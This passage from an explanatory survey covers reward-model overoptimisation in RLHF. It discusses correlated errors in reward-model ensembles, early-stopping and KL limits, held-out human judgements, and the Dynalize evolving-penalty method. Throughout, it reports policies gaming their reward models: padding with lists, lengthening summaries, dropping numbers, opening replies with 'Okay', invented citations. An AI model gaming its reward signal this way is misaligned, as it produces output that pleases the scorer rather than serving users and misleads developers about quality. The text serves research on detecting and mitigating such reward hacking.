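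Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the policies wrote after reinforcement learning. Lists made up about 8% of the chatbot replies in the preference data, but roughly half of the replies from the policy trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the ensemble's members gave these changes higher scores, so the ensemble did not prevent them. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies, but underestimate it far from their training data. Training can move the policy into regions where every member's scores are wrong in the same direction.

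### How much another model adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to a fifth. If the errors have correlation ρ and variance σ², the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many models the developer adds. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If their errors had equal variance, this implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a hundred models would be equivalent to about 1.8. The real correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in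 that judge looks like an error all the models share.

They also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If three models each give a reply a score of 2, the reply may deserve a 2, or it may deserve a −1 and all three models overrate it by 3.

Their results also cast doubt on the advantage Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules. On 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, choosing by the mean score of five models gave a correct answer 10% of the time. Choosing by the minimum score or with the disagreement penalty gave 10.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But choosing among 32 answers is a far weaker search than choosing among 12,500, so the cautious rules may matter more under heavier optimisation.

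Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of both because their members share most of their parameters, but such members probably share more of their errors.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to give low scores to a policy that picks high-scoring replies, while still fitting the human comparisons. This can lower scores that the comparisons don't support, but it can't correct mistakes people made in the comparisons.

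### Stopping near the peak

Even with a cautious score, training can go past the point where true quality peaks. A developer can try to stop near the peak by limiting the number of training steps, the KL divergence or the proxy score. Setting any of these limits requires some knowledge of where the peak is.

A limit on steps works only if the next run peaks at about the same time as earlier ones. A KL limit has to suit the task and the training method, and Aouad and colleagues' rule gives only how fast the limit should grow with the data.

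A limit on the proxy score requires the score at which true quality peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues. The developer first trains several policies without a KL penalty, plots their proxy scores against a gold model's scores and chooses the most conservative turning point as the target. The final policy can then maximise

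μ (average proxy score − target) − KL(π‖π₀)

The weight μ rises while the score is below the target and falls when the score is above it, so the policy's score should settle near the target. This saves the developer from guessing a fixed penalty weight. But finding the target takes several training runs with a gold model, and a new reward model needs a new target.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes an early-stopping method that provably avoids the decline if the developer knows how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. The method represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward function becomes a direction in which to move the policy. If the true reward's direction is at most 30° from the proxy's, no step within 60° of the proxy's direction can lower the true reward. Training starts close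 to the proxy's direction but has to turn away from it as the policy reaches the limits of what any policy can do. The developer stops training when the next step would fall outside the 60° range.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so the method may stop while the true reward is still rising. When Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs in small simulated environments, the true reward declined in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, stopping early could only have lost reward or made no difference. The angle is also hard to determine for a chatbot, because nobody can write down the true reward.

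### What held-out judgements can supply

The proxy score can keep rising after the peak, so developers need another way to detect it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements held out from training. A developer could also collect such judgements during training, by saving the policy at intervals and having people compare each saved version's replies with the starting policy's. With 400 comparisons per version, the developer would probably notice a fall in the win rate from 65% to 55%, but not from 65% to 62%.

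Judging only early versions and extrapolating would require fewer judgments, but small measurement errors can then shift the predicted peak a lot. In the earlier best-of-n example, the gain is 0.44 at a KL of 0.25 nats and 0.75 at 1 nat. Fitting the law to these two points puts the peak at 4 nats. If the second measurement were 0.80, the fitted peak would move to about 10 nats, and at 0.70 it would move to about 2.3. It is safer to keep judging new versions until quality has clearly stopped rising, then go back to the best one.

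A formal guarantee needs a large sample. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much quality a search can lose through the reward models' errors. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance of the models' errors was typically 0.017. They calculate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to make the allowance as small as the variance.

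Like other human comparisons, held-out judgements locate the peak only in what the judges can see, and the delayed outcome may peak earlier.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

Stopping early gives up any improvement that further training on the reward model could bring. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) try to keep training useful for longer with Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged but subtracts penalties from its scores for behaviours that the policy seems to be exploiting.

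Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies, along with their scores, and looks for flaws in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description of the flaw. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the list, and the policy trains on

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose a rambling reply scores 2 and a direct one scores 1. If the rambling reply triggers three penalties, its reward falls to 0.5, and training favours the direct reply. A penalty is dropped from the list once no sampled reply triggers it.

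Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the counselling benchmark rated conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. The creative writing benchmark rated stories from 0 to 100.

| | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
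| Counselling, best version | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best version | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, after 200 steps | 54.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the final Dynalize policy did better than the best version trained on the reward model alone, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched it on these benchmarks. Dynalize reduced the decline but did not eliminate it, since its scores still fell somewhat from their peaks.

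Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic". More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the behaviours that Dynalize had found. The average was more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

The counselling gains were largest on the benchmark's measure of natural, non-formulaic communication, which is close to what many of the penalties target. On clinical accuracy, Dynalize scored 3.73 late in training, only slightly above the 3.66 of the best version trained without it. Language models judged all these results. The main judge also wrote the penalties, though two other models gave similar results for counselling.

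### Why retraining did not stop the exploitation

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model. They took replies from training and paired good ones that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model.

The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. When a policy was trained on the new model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its score from the reward model kept climbing. In a run with Dynalize on the new reward model, the penalised behaviours were mostly different from those penalised with the old one.

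The change in behaviours suggests that retraining corrected some of the old errors and that the policy then exploited others. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such errors are hard to avoid because a reward model compresses many human aims into a single score, so very different replies can score equally well. In the earlier example of a frozen reward model, replies with invented citations scored 2 and made up half the output after about five rounds. If retraining removed that error but left an equally rare one that scored 1.5, replies with the remaining error would make up half the output after about six and a half rounds.

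The new pairs may also have passed on errors from the old reward model. A reply counted as good only if it scored in the old model's top quarter, so a flaw that the old model rewarded and no penalty described could end up on the preferred side. Language models wrote and applied the penalties that produced the labels, and the researchers retrained the reward model only once before freezing it again. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that repeated rounds of fresh gold-model judgements reduce overoptimisation.

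A reward model can get much better at handling the exploited behaviours with almost no change in accuracy if the test comparisons contain few of them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions more generally whether accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

### Exploits that have not appeared yet

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize cannot prevent an exploit before it appears in the policy's replies. Until a penalty explicitly covered the habit of starting with "Okay", the habit spread just as it did without Dynalize.

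The method can also miss rare behaviours. It samples two replies to each of 16 prompts and keeps a proposed penalty only if the flaw appears for at least two prompts. If 10% of replies contain the flaw, about 84% of samples meet this condition, but if 1% do, only about 4% of samples meet it. Missing a rare verbal habit is acceptable if the habit does harm only when it becomes common, but dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 replies could go unnoticed throughout training.

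The language model that proposes penalties must also be able to detect a flaw from the text. It could detect that the school's software puts the same joke in every lesson plan, but it would have much more trouble detecting a sensible-sounding teaching method that leaves pupils unable to add fractions a year later.
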